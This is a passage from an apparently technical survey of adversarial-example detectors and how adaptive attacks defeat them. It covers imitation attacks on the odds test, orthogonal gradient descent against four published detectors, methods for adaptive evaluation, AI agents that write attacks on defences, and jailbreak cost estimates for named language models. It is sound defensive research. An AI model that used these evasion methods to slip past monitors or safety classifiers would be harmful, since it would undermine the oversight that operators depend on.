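They also chose the rounding cutoff at random, which cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three cutoffs at once raised the rate to 47%, but had to change the images more. When targeting the least likely label, this attacker succeeded 29% of the time, more often than the original attack had against the fixed cutoff. The original attack was therefore probably not the best one available, even against the fixed cutoff.

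### The odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used random noise instead of squeezing. They argued that attacks find directions so precise that a random nudge tends to move the image back towards its true class. Their test measures this movement in the classifier's raw scores. If $f_y(x)$ is the score of the predicted label $y$ and $f_z(x)$ that of some other label $z$, then

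$$f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) - f_y(x), \qquad \bar g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\!\left[\frac{f_{y,z}(x+\eta) - f_{y,z}(x) - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise, $\mathbb{E}_\eta$ is the average over many draws, and $\mu_{y,z}$ and $\sigma_{y,z}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the change on ordinary images. The detector flags the image if $\bar g_{y,z}$ exceeds a threshold for at least one $z$.

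Suppose an attacked picture of a cat scores 7 for "cat" and 10 for "truck", a difference of −3. Adding noise changes the average scores to 7.5 and 8.5, a difference of −1, so the difference has risen by 2. If noise raises this difference by 0.2 on average in pictures of real trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the test score is (2 − 0.2)/0.5 = 3.6. The label that gains most is also a good guess at what the picture really shows.

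The test seemed to avoid the main weakness of dropout uncertainty, which was that it largely measured how close an image was to a boundary between labels. Roth and colleagues found that their attacked images were slightly farther from the nearest boundary than ordinary ones. On their best CIFAR-10 network, the test detected 99.1% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.2%. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6%, with false positive rates of 1.9% or less.

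Roth and colleagues also tried an attack that accounted for the noise. It averaged the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, much as Carlini and Wagner had averaged over random networks to defeat dropout. The statistical test still detected between 71% and 81% of attacks, at false positive rates of 3% to 5%. Attacking the test statistic directly was less effective. They concluded that an attacker aware of the defence could not evade it.

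Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a survey that broke thirteen defences, worked out why this adaptive attack had failed. Leaving out the standardisation, they split the test score into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{f_y(x) - f_z(x)}_{s_2}$$

In the cat example, $s_1$ is −1 and $s_2$ is 3. $s_1$ is high when noise easily changes the label, which is typical of attacks that make the smallest possible change to the image. $s_2$ is high when the classifier is unusually confident, which is typical of attacks that make the error as large as possible. If noise shrinks the wrong label's lead from 30 points to 24, the label is still far from changing, but the score is 6 and the detector flags the image. Averaging over noisy copies lowers $s_1$ but does not reduce excessive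 confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until its raw scores matched that image's, so the classifier had a normal level of confidence in the wrong label. The simplest version of the detector caught 17% of these attacks. When the attack also matched the scores under noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time. The attacks kept to the original paper's limit on pixel changes, 8/255 of the full range.

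Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found a very similar attack. They recorded the average raw scores for each class, with and without noise, and made attacked images imitate the averages for the target class. At an FPR of 5%, the test's TPR against this attack was at most 2.2% at every noise level they tried. At the noise level where the attack did worst, the test caught 99.9% of standard attacks.

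Hosseini and colleagues then tried to improve the test by replacing its fixed formula with a small neural network that took the raw scores with and without noise as input. The network outperformed the original test on standard attacks, but caught no more than 1.6% of the imitations at a 5% FPR. Retraining it on imitations raised its TPR to 62.7%, but an attacker who added the retrained detector to the objective reduced that to 1.7%.

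Finally, they ran 25 rounds of attacking the current detector and training it on the results. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitation attacks, apparently a considerable improvement. But a fresh attack on it cut its TPR to 2.9%, so it flagged attacks less often than ordinary images.

Hosseini and colleagues concluded that raw scores cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. That goes somewhat beyond their experiment, which used one fixed classifier, a small detector and 1,000 new attacks per round. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that matching another image's raw scores is hard against a classifier trained on adversarial examples. They left open whether the odds test might do better with such a classifier.

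*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) continues the work on retraining, treating it as a game in which the attacker adjusts the image and the defender adjusts the detector. The gap between 83.1% and 2.9% is a reason to test any such detector with new attacks on its final version, since attacks from earlier rounds can make it look far better than it is.

### Distance-based detectors

Two other well-known detectors measure where an image lies among the network's internal features. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how quickly the number of neighbours around an image grows with distance. Doubling the radius gives about four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a three-dimensional cloud. The detector works only if the neighbourhoods of attacked images look higher-dimensional than those of ordinary images.

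Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features $\phi(x)$ lie from the average $\mu$ for a class, allowing for how much the class normally varies in each direction:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. If trucks vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 units counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second.

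*Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) made this kind of comparison visible. The network stores pictures as prototypes of each class, and the detector compares the input with the prototype the input activates most strongly. If the network labels a cat "truck", the prototype will probably show a truck, so the mismatch is easy to see. Nakka and Salzmann reported better results than local intrinsic dimensionality on standard attacks.

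*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) reports that the two distance measures often do worse on deeper networks and more complex data. The imitation attacks on the odds test suggest that if an attacker can match an ordinary image's internal features as well as its raw scores, both distances should look ordinary too.

### Orthogonal gradient attacks

By 2021 it was common for designers to attack their own detectors, usually by minimising a weighted sum of two quantities:

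$$\mathcal{L}_f(x') + \lambda\, g(x')$$

The first is the classifier's loss for the attacker's target label, and the second is the detector's score, which is below zero when the image passes. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, argued that this method often makes detectors look stronger than they are.

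The attacker can change the pixels only by a limited amount. A weighted sum keeps rewarding a lower detector score even after the image has passed, so the search can use up that limit making the image look far more ordinary than the detector requires, while the classifier still labels it correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste". Adjusting $\lambda$ may not solve the problem, because nobody knows the right value in advance and a value that suits the start of a search can be wrong by the end. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout had failed for a similar reason.

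Bryniarski and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one, selective descent, works on one goal at each step. If the classifier does not yet give the wanted label, the step works only toward that label, and otherwise it improves only the detector score. When the two goals conflict, each step may undo the one before.

Their second remedy, orthogonal descent, removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. When the attack is working on the classifier, it moves against

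$$v = \nabla \mathcal{L}_f - \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_f \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\,\nabla g$$

and it swaps the roles of $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $g$ when it is working on the detector. In the earlier example with two coordinates, where the attack needs $x_1 + x_2$ to reach 2 while $x_2$ stays at or below 0.5, an ordinary step from the origin heads towards (1, 1). Taking away the part along $x_2$ leaves a step along $x_1$ alone, and the attack reaches (2, 0) without triggering the detector. This is farther than the best solution, (1.5, 0.5), but an attacker with a fixed budget only needs to stay within it.

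They tested four published detectors that nobody had broken before:

- **Honeypots.** The designers train the classifier to respond strongly to certain planted patterns, which act as bait. Attacks tend to drift towards these patterns, and the detector looks for the internal activity they cause.
- **Dense layer analysis.** A second network learns to tell the classifier's internal activity on attacked images from its activity on ordinary ones.
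- **Sensitivity inconsistency.** A second classifier sees a transformed version of the image, and the detector compares the two sets of predictions. This is close in spirit to feature squeezing.
- **Steganalysis.** The detector uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique borrowed from the search for hidden messages in images.

An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the image a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector, set to a 5% false positive rate, let it through. In the original papers, attacks had succeeded at most 13% of the time. With changes limited to about 8/255 per pixel, the new attacks succeeded every time against all four detectors. No usable threshold would have made any of the detectors effective, since even at a threshold that rejects half of all ordinary images, the better of the two methods still succeeded between 62%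 and 98% of the time.

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked three of the four detectors using the designers' own code and models, and the designers of honeypots and dense layer analysis confirmed that the attacks worked. They rebuilt the fourth, the steganalysis detector, and replaced its original classifier with a small neural network. That result shows that attackers can control the pixel statistics, but leaves some doubt about whether the attack would work on the exact published system.

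It is harder to say how much of the success came from the orthogonal steps, because the paper compares its attacks with the figures in the original publications and not with a carefully tuned weighted sum on the same detectors. Under a tighter limit on pixel changes, selective descent beat dense layer analysis 83% of the time, while orthogonal descent beat it only 37% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues warned against applying the method to new defences without thinking about how each one works.

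### Detectors from 2026

Zhou and colleagues also attacked the two measures in their batch test, USAD, one at a time. In batches of 50, detection fell from 100% to 61% for the spread of features and to 91% for the response to noise. They suggest it is hard to make an attacked image stable under noise without undoing the attack.

The odds test is a reason for caution, since it too measured the response to noise and did well in its designers' own adaptive test. The attack on USAD raises the classification error while lowering the detector's statistic. This kind of direct approach worked poorly against the odds test, and it may also waste part of its budget in the way Bryniarski and colleagues described. A stronger attacker could choose a different ordinary image for each member of the batch and imitate that image's features. The spread would then look normal, and the response to noise might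 too.

USAD's mathematical guarantees do not rule this out. They limit false alarms and establish that detection approaches certainty as batches grow, provided that the attacked images differ from clean ones in spread or in their response to noise. The detection guarantee does not cover an attacker who removes both differences. Zhou and colleagues also note that harmless changes in the incoming images can set off the alarm if they affect spread or noise response.

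Other new detectors still get their headline results mainly from fixed attacks. AEGIS makes randomly altered copies of each image, measures how much the predictions and internal features vary, and combines these measures with entropy. Boughdiri and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.921 across five kinds of attack on small photographs. AEGIS learns to identify each of those same five kinds, and Boughdiri and colleagues list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

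The table compares the original claims with the later attacks. "Caught" is the true positive rate, and "success" means an attack fooled both the classifier and the detector. The attacks by Sharma and Chen were stronger than the original attacks but did not target the detector.

| Signal | First claim | Result under later or adaptive attack | Who ran the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, early version | 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against Carlini–Wagner attacks, according to *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* | 100% success on both | Warren He and colleagues |
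| Feature squeezing, final version, MNIST | Caught 98% at 4.0% FPR | 24–68% success with unlimited changes; 1% or less with changes clipped to 0.3 | Its designers, with outside attack code |
| Feature squeezing, final version, CIFAR-10 | Caught 85% at 4.9% FPR | Up to 100% success | Sharma and Chen |
| Odds test | Caught 99.1% at 0.2% FPR | Caught 71–81% | Its designers |
| Odds test | As above | Caught at most 2.2% at 5% FPR | Hosseini and colleagues |
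| Odds test | As above | Caught 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Raw scores, detector retrained once | Caught 62.7% at 5% FPR | Caught 1.7% | Its designers |
| Raw scores, detector retrained 25 times | Caught 83.1% at 5% FPR | Caught 2.9% | Its designers |
| Honeypots | 2% success | 100% success | Bryniarski and colleagues |
| Dense layer analysis | At most 13% success | 100% success | Bryniarski and colleagues |
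| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% success | 100% success | Bryniarski and colleagues |
| Steganalysis | 3% success | 100% success on a rebuilt version | Bryniarski and colleagues |
| USAD, batches of ten | Caught 100% of batches at 5% FPR | Caught 82% of batches | Its designers |

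## How an adaptive evaluation is done, and how it can mislead

An attack on a detector fails either because no adversarial examples exist within the attacker's limit or because the attack missed the ones that do. Roth and colleagues' attack on their own odds test failed for the second reason.

The more often an attack breaks weak defences, the stronger the evidence that a defence is robust when the attack fails against it. Suppose one new defence in ten is robust, and an attack breaks half of the weak ones. Out of 100 defences, the attack fails against 10 robust ones and 45 weak ones, so a defence that survives has only an 18% chance of being robust. If the attack instead breaks 99% of weak defences, it fails against the same 10 robust ones and about one weak one, and the chance rises to 92%. Most of the work in a good evaluation goes into showing that the attack would break nearly any weak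 defence.

### Hidden gradients

Most attacks on image detectors follow the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each pixel affects the attacker's objective. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, as the rounding used in feature squeezing does. If a defence rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth, 0.34 and 0.341 both become 0.3, so the gradient is zero.

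*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the limits its designers had set. Most of the nine tried to label attacked images correctly rather than detect them, but attacks on detectors use the same kind of search and can also fail when gradients are hidden.

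To get past a step like rounding, they ran the defence as usual but left that step out when computing the gradient. If $g$ is a preprocessing step that changes the image only slightly, and $f$ is the rest of the model, then

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(\hat{x})}$$

For example, if $f(u) = u^2$ and a pixel value of 0.34 is rounded to 0.3, the true gradient through the rounding is zero. The approximation gives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, close to the 0.68 the attacker would get without rounding. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

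Athalye and colleagues attacked randomised defences by averaging the gradient over several random draws at every step, much as Carlini and Wagner had done against dropout. One defence randomly switched off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it with a one-step attack that used a single draw. Averaging ten draws per step cut its accuracy to zero. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but that attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

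There were sometimes signs in the original results that the attack was too weak. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. But adversarial examples built against a different model and transferred to this one had cut accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and can use any attack that a less informed attacker can, so the white-box attack should have reduced accuracy at least as much. The attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

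Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- Random changes find adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.
- Raising the limit on the size of the change doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit at all still fails on some images.

The last sign should apply to detectors too. An attacker who can change every pixel freely could submit an ordinary photograph from another class, and a usable detector has to accept nearly all such photographs. Hidden gradients may not produce these signs, so their absence is weaker evidence than their presence.

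The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below what had been claimed. The stronger defence kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and its designers had already run all of these checks. The failure to break these defences is some evidence that they are robust, because the attackers had just broken seven others and tried hard to find a stronger attack.

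They also recommend scoring each image by whichever attack does best on it. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, reporting either attack alone gives an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to zero.

### Thirteen defences and their designers' own attacks

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to see whether this had solved the problem. Five of them reject suspicious inputs. Most of the designers had made a real attempt at an adaptive test, but at least three of the defences came with none.

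All thirteen defenses were weaker than claimed, and most added no robustness over a baseline model. The designers of twelve of them replied and confirmed the results. The successful attacks used only existing techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced, so the problem was how the designers had applied those techniques.

One recurring error was to give the attack an objective it could improve without getting closer to success. A defence called asymmetrical adversarial training has a separate detector for each class. If the classifier labels an image "truck", the defence consults only the truck detector and rejects the image if its score is below a threshold. The designers' attack first made the classifier mislabel the image, then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. Suppose the classifier now wrongly labels the image "truck", the threshold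 is 0, the truck detector gives −3 and the ship detector gives −1. The attack can improve its objective by raising the ship score to 2, but the defence still rejects the image because the truck score is −3.

Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time and raised only the score of that label's detector. At a false positive rate of 5%, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. In a version where the detectors also did the classifying, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

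Objectives with many terms cause similar trouble. Another detector flagged an image if noise changed the prediction, or if an ordinary attack needed too many steps to change the label. The designers attacked it using a sum of four terms, which was very hard to minimise. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that the classifier got confidently wrong, then searched the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both tests. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy to zero, and the detector flagged none of the images.

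Some attacks stopped too early. One defence combined several deliberately different networks. Its original evaluation ran three similar attacks for ten steps each and found 48% accuracy under a small limit on pixel changes. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Three random restarts brought it to 7%. A different type of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, brought it to 5%, and to zero when repeated. Running three attacks had added little to the original test because all three tended to fail on the same images.

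Evaluations still mishandled randomness two years after Athalye and colleagues had explained how to deal with it. One defence blends each input with randomly chosen images before classifying it. To test it, its designers built several adversarial examples separately and averaged them, which left accuracy at about 57%. But averaging several failed attacks usually produces another failed attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the attack and averaged the gradient at each step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, about the same as without the defence. The original results already showed signs of a problem, since the adaptive attack had done only slightly better than one that ignored the blending.

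A randomised defence can also fail on unaltered inputs. One classifier in the study misread 5% to 10% of unaltered digits on each try, so an attacker could submit the same image until the classifier misread it. At 10% per try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 65%. This matters for any randomised monitor whose operator doesn't limit repeated attempts.

Finally, some designers did not check whether their attack could work. One team reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half its full range. That is enough to turn any image a uniform grey, so accuracy should have been no better than guessing among the ten classes. The attack failed because a series of logarithms and exponentials made the gradient numerically unstable. After Tramèr and colleagues removed these and strengthened the attack, accuracy at the usual limit of about 8/255 fell from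 57% to under 5%.

A similar check showed that a speech detector had been poorly tested. The detector transcribes the first part of a recording and compares the result with the start of the full transcript, which makes it a kind of feature-discrepancy test. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks. One was almost exactly right in principle, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the sound. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version, which produced the transcript they wanted and evaded the detector every time. Its median distortion was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 when there was no detector to evade.

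Asymmetrical adversarial training kept some accuracy under their own attacks, and they explained why they trusted those figures. The defence was simple and showed no sign of hidden gradients, and the attacks were simple enough that bugs were unlikely. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Other researchers still have to take this judgement of the attacks' quality partly on trust.

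### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct check. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then run the designers' attack on the altered model. If the attack finds no adversarial example, its failure on the original model is little evidence that the original is robust.

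The test leaves most of the network alone. For an image $x$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on the change, it draws many random points well inside the limit and one point $x_b$ exactly at the limit. It then replaces the network's last layer with a new one that has only two labels,

$$h(x') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot \phi(x') + b > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\phi(x')$ is the network's internal representation. Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that the original image and all the inner points get label 0 while $x_b$ gets label 1. If no setting separates them perfectly, the test skips that image. Otherwise $x_b$ is a valid adversarial example for the new classifier, and any step in the network that hid the gradient before is still there. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds some point with label 1.

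In most of their tests, Zimmermann and colleagues used 999 random inner points and one planted point. As a control, they also searched for an adversarial example by picking points at random. If random picks do nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to show anything.

Detectors need two versions of the test, and a good adaptive attack should pass both. In the regular version, the planted point must also go unflagged, so the test redraws $x_b$ until the detector passes it. An attack that ignores the detector could still get a high score here, because a detector built for the original task may rarely flag anything in the new one. The inverted version therefore plants a point that the detector does flag, and the attack has to find an input that gets label 1 and is flagged. If the detector flags 5% of the points where an attack might end up, an attack that ignores it would score about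 95% on the regular test and 5% on the inverted one.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, including three detectors, and required a score of at least 0.95. The original attacks on eleven of them scored below that. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. No one had yet broken the other two, so their test results amounted to a prediction that they could be broken as well.

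One defence was a training method with a claimed accuracy of 60.15% under attack. Its designers' attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, which Zimmermann and colleagues traced to a setting that let the model's behaviour change during the attack. With that setting corrected and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found the planted example every time and reduced the real defence's accuracy to 1% or less. The other defence was a detector, which its designers had tested with an attack that ignored it. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted test. A new attack that imitated the internal features of an ordinary image scored 0.99 and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

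Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. In one, the attack worked properly, but its designers had set it to move away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's existing mistakes. The test could not reveal this because the planted classifier never starts out wrong. In the other, random sampling found an adversarial example more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder.

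Failing the test is not conclusive either, since four of the improved attacks that broke these defences still scored below 0.95, including Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on honeypots. And because all thirteen defences were weaker than claimed, the study can't show how a good evaluation of a robust defence would score. The test also assumes a particular kind of last layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues expect the designers of unusual defences to write their own version. A prompt monitor would need its own version, since text has no direct equivalent of a random point at a fixed distance from an image.

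### Automated attacks

Tramèr and colleagues insisted that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. They gave a good reason: for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack, a fixed package and the best automated attack of the time, covered four of the thirteen defences they studied and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. It could not be applied directly to detectors.

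AI agents are a different kind of automation because they can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do this on 24 exercises from a self-study course, which are defences rewritten to be easy to analyse, and on 51 implementations of defences from researchers' own code. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke almost as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

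Carlini, Rando and colleagues' March 2025 preprint shows where agents got stuck. The agents had to complete four stages in order for each defence. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best agent on real code at that time, got 31 of the 51 defences running, made 22 usable for gradient descent, and completed a one-step attack on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. An attack counted as a success if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

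Half of its 40 failures therefore came before it had a working version of the defence to attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library, largely because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The old code protected these defences more than their design did, so a defender who cites an agent's failure as evidence of robustness would need to show how far the agent got. A success is more informative, but Carlini and colleagues caution that some of their implementations may be simplified or badly tuned, so breaking one does not prove that the published method is broken.

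These scores are from 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then, so current agents could probably score well above 37%. Similarly, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models.

Attempts are also cheap, averaging \$0.51 to \$3.74 per defence in the preprint, depending on the model. At that price, researchers have little excuse for publishing a defence without first letting several agents try to break it. Surviving such a test should be stronger evidence as the agents improve, but only if the same agents reliably break comparable defences known to be weak. The planted-example test could supply some of these weak defences.

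More automated attacks won't help if designers discard the ones that don't work. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents that use tools, left one adaptive attack out of its reported stress tests on one benchmark because that attack barely improved on the original ones. The paper discloses this and says the setting needs other attack strategies. But Tramèr and colleagues treat an adaptive attack that does little better than a static one as a warning sign. Such a result is therefore a reason to look for a better attack before drawing conclusions about robustness.

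### Is the white-box standard too strict?

Almost all of these evaluations are white-box, and people who design defences sometimes object to that. One group, whose defence transforms images, argued that keeping the random choices secret was crucial to a strong defence. Athalye and colleagues accept that this defence may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it transforms images.

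They think a convincing claim should at least assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and how the defender trained it, and can query the model. The weights can stay secret if the claim says so. They object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. A defence that takes ten seconds to attack, they say, is no more robust than one that takes one second.

That seems right for a tenfold difference in seconds, but less so for a large difference in money. An operator may be satisfied with a monitor that makes attacks too expensive for most people. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks leading language models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026 it reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under \$300. It found no universal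 jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated \$14,000. A white-box test that broke all four would not show this difference, which matters to anyone deciding which safeguards to copy.

A defender who claims robustness only against black-box attacks still has to test against strong ones. Many designers test only with attacks transferred from another model, and Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best of these typically succeed less than half the time. Attacks that query the defence itself can do much better, and sometimes beat white-box attacks because they don't need the gradients that the defence has hidden.

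Cost estimates also depend on the attacks the testers tried. The \$14,000 figure means FAR.AI found nothing cheaper with its attacks, and a better attack could lower it without any change to the models.

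## What theory says about detection, and whether it carries over to text

The attacks described so far broke detectors one at a time, so they cannot show whether a detector that nobody has attacked yet would fail. A proof can cover every detector of a given kind if its assumptions hold. For images, the most useful result links detection to classifying altered images correctly, a problem with better benchmarks and a longer record of defences that lasted.

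### Turning a detector into a classifier

Noticing that someone has tampered with an image may be easier than working out what the image originally showed, but by less than it seems. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can be used to build a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$, although the classifier may be extremely slow.

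Let $f$ be a classifier that can also reject an input, which we write as $\bot$. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image $x$ with true label $y$ if

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat x) \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ whenever }\; d(x, \hat x) \le \epsilon$$

So $f$ must label the original correctly, and it must either correctly label or reject every altered version within the limit. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

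The new classifier $g$ first runs $f$ on its input image $\hat x$. If $f$ gives a label, $g$ returns it. If $f$ rejects, $g$ searches all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $f$ accepts, and returns the label $f$ gives that image.

To see why this works, suppose $f$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ and the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. If $f$ accepts the result, its label is correct by assumption. If $f$ rejects it, the search is bound to find something, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ and $f$ accepts $x$. The search might find a different image $x'$ first, but

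$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ lies in the region where $f$ never gives a wrong label. Either way $g$ returns $y$. This holds for every image on which $f$ is robust, so $g$ is robust on at least as large a share of images.

In a one-dimensional example, images lie on a line, with a cat at 0 and $\epsilon = 2$. The detector labels images up to 0.5 "cat", rejects everything from there to 2, and labels images beyond 2 "truck". It rejects an attacked image at 0.9, so the classifier searches from −0.1 to 1.9, where every accepted image is labeled "cat". For an attack at 1.5, the search would run from 0.5 to 2.5 and could return "truck", but the guarantee doesn't cover this attack because it is more than $\epsilon/2$ from the cat.

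Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any image within $\epsilon/2$ of an image the classifier labels differently. Ignoring computing time, then, the only benefit of being able to reject inputs is robustness to attacks twice as large.

### Using the reduction to check claims

Tramèr tested the claims made for 14 published detectors by working out what each implied for classification and comparing that with the best classifiers known. When a paper reported only error rates, he took the accuracy under attack to be at least 100% minus the sum of the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so accuracy under attack would be at least 56% at a distance of 4. The best classifier he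 knew of had only 10% accuracy under attack at a distance of 2.

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed. The table shows results for several signals from earlier sections, with accuracies as of about 2021.

| Detector | Images and limit $\epsilon$ | Accuracy the detector implies at $\epsilon/2$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, distance 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
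| Kernel density with dropout | CIFAR-10, distance 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, distance 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Odds test | CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |

The odds test, one of the two exceptions, made a claim modest enough to be believable but still failed completely against imitation attacks. So the check can expose an implausible claim, but a claim that passes may still be wrong. The check also needs two error rates measured at the same threshold, so it can't be applied to a paper that reports only AUROC.

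The twelve claims could still be true, because the classifier in the reduction may be too slow to run. It has to search the region around an input for an image that the detector accepts, and even when the region is small, this is a hard optimisation problem with no efficient general solution. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if every robust classifier were too slow to use.

Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by spending more computing time on them. Robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training reaches 100% accuracy under attack on its own CIFAR-10 training images but loses much of it on new ones, and for one artificial task, robustness provably takes more examples however much computing power is available. The reduction uses no extra data and does all its extra computing after the image arrives. So if a detector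 beat the table's last column, its designers would have made a breakthrough in classification without noticing, which is possible but unlikely.

Defences with mathematical guarantees also fit this pattern. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered kept 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 4/255, and a certified detector kept 37% at twice that limit. The detector was also fast, so it in effect achieved what the slow construction offers in theory.

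Theory gives some reason to take the loophole seriously. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, constructed a task on which a defender who computes more after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and on this artificial task, in which each question has many valid answers. It doesn't show that extra computation helps with photographs.

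### What is left of it for prompts

The proof depends on a measure of distance, because it adds two small changes together and needs the total to stay within the limit. Researchers have no agreed limit of this kind for text, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. If distance were the number of tokens an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces, the first half of the reduction would hold. But the result would only cover attackers who make a few edits, and a jailbreaker can rewrite the whole prompt.

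In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) propose constraining attacks by fluency instead. They score text with a simple model that predicts each token from the one before it, using counts from a trillion tokens of text. A prompt is allowed if no stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity above 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. They also count the computation each attack needs, which helps in comparing different attacks. But the fluency constraint doesn't make the reduction apply to text, because a set of fluent prompts has no central point from which to measure half a distance.

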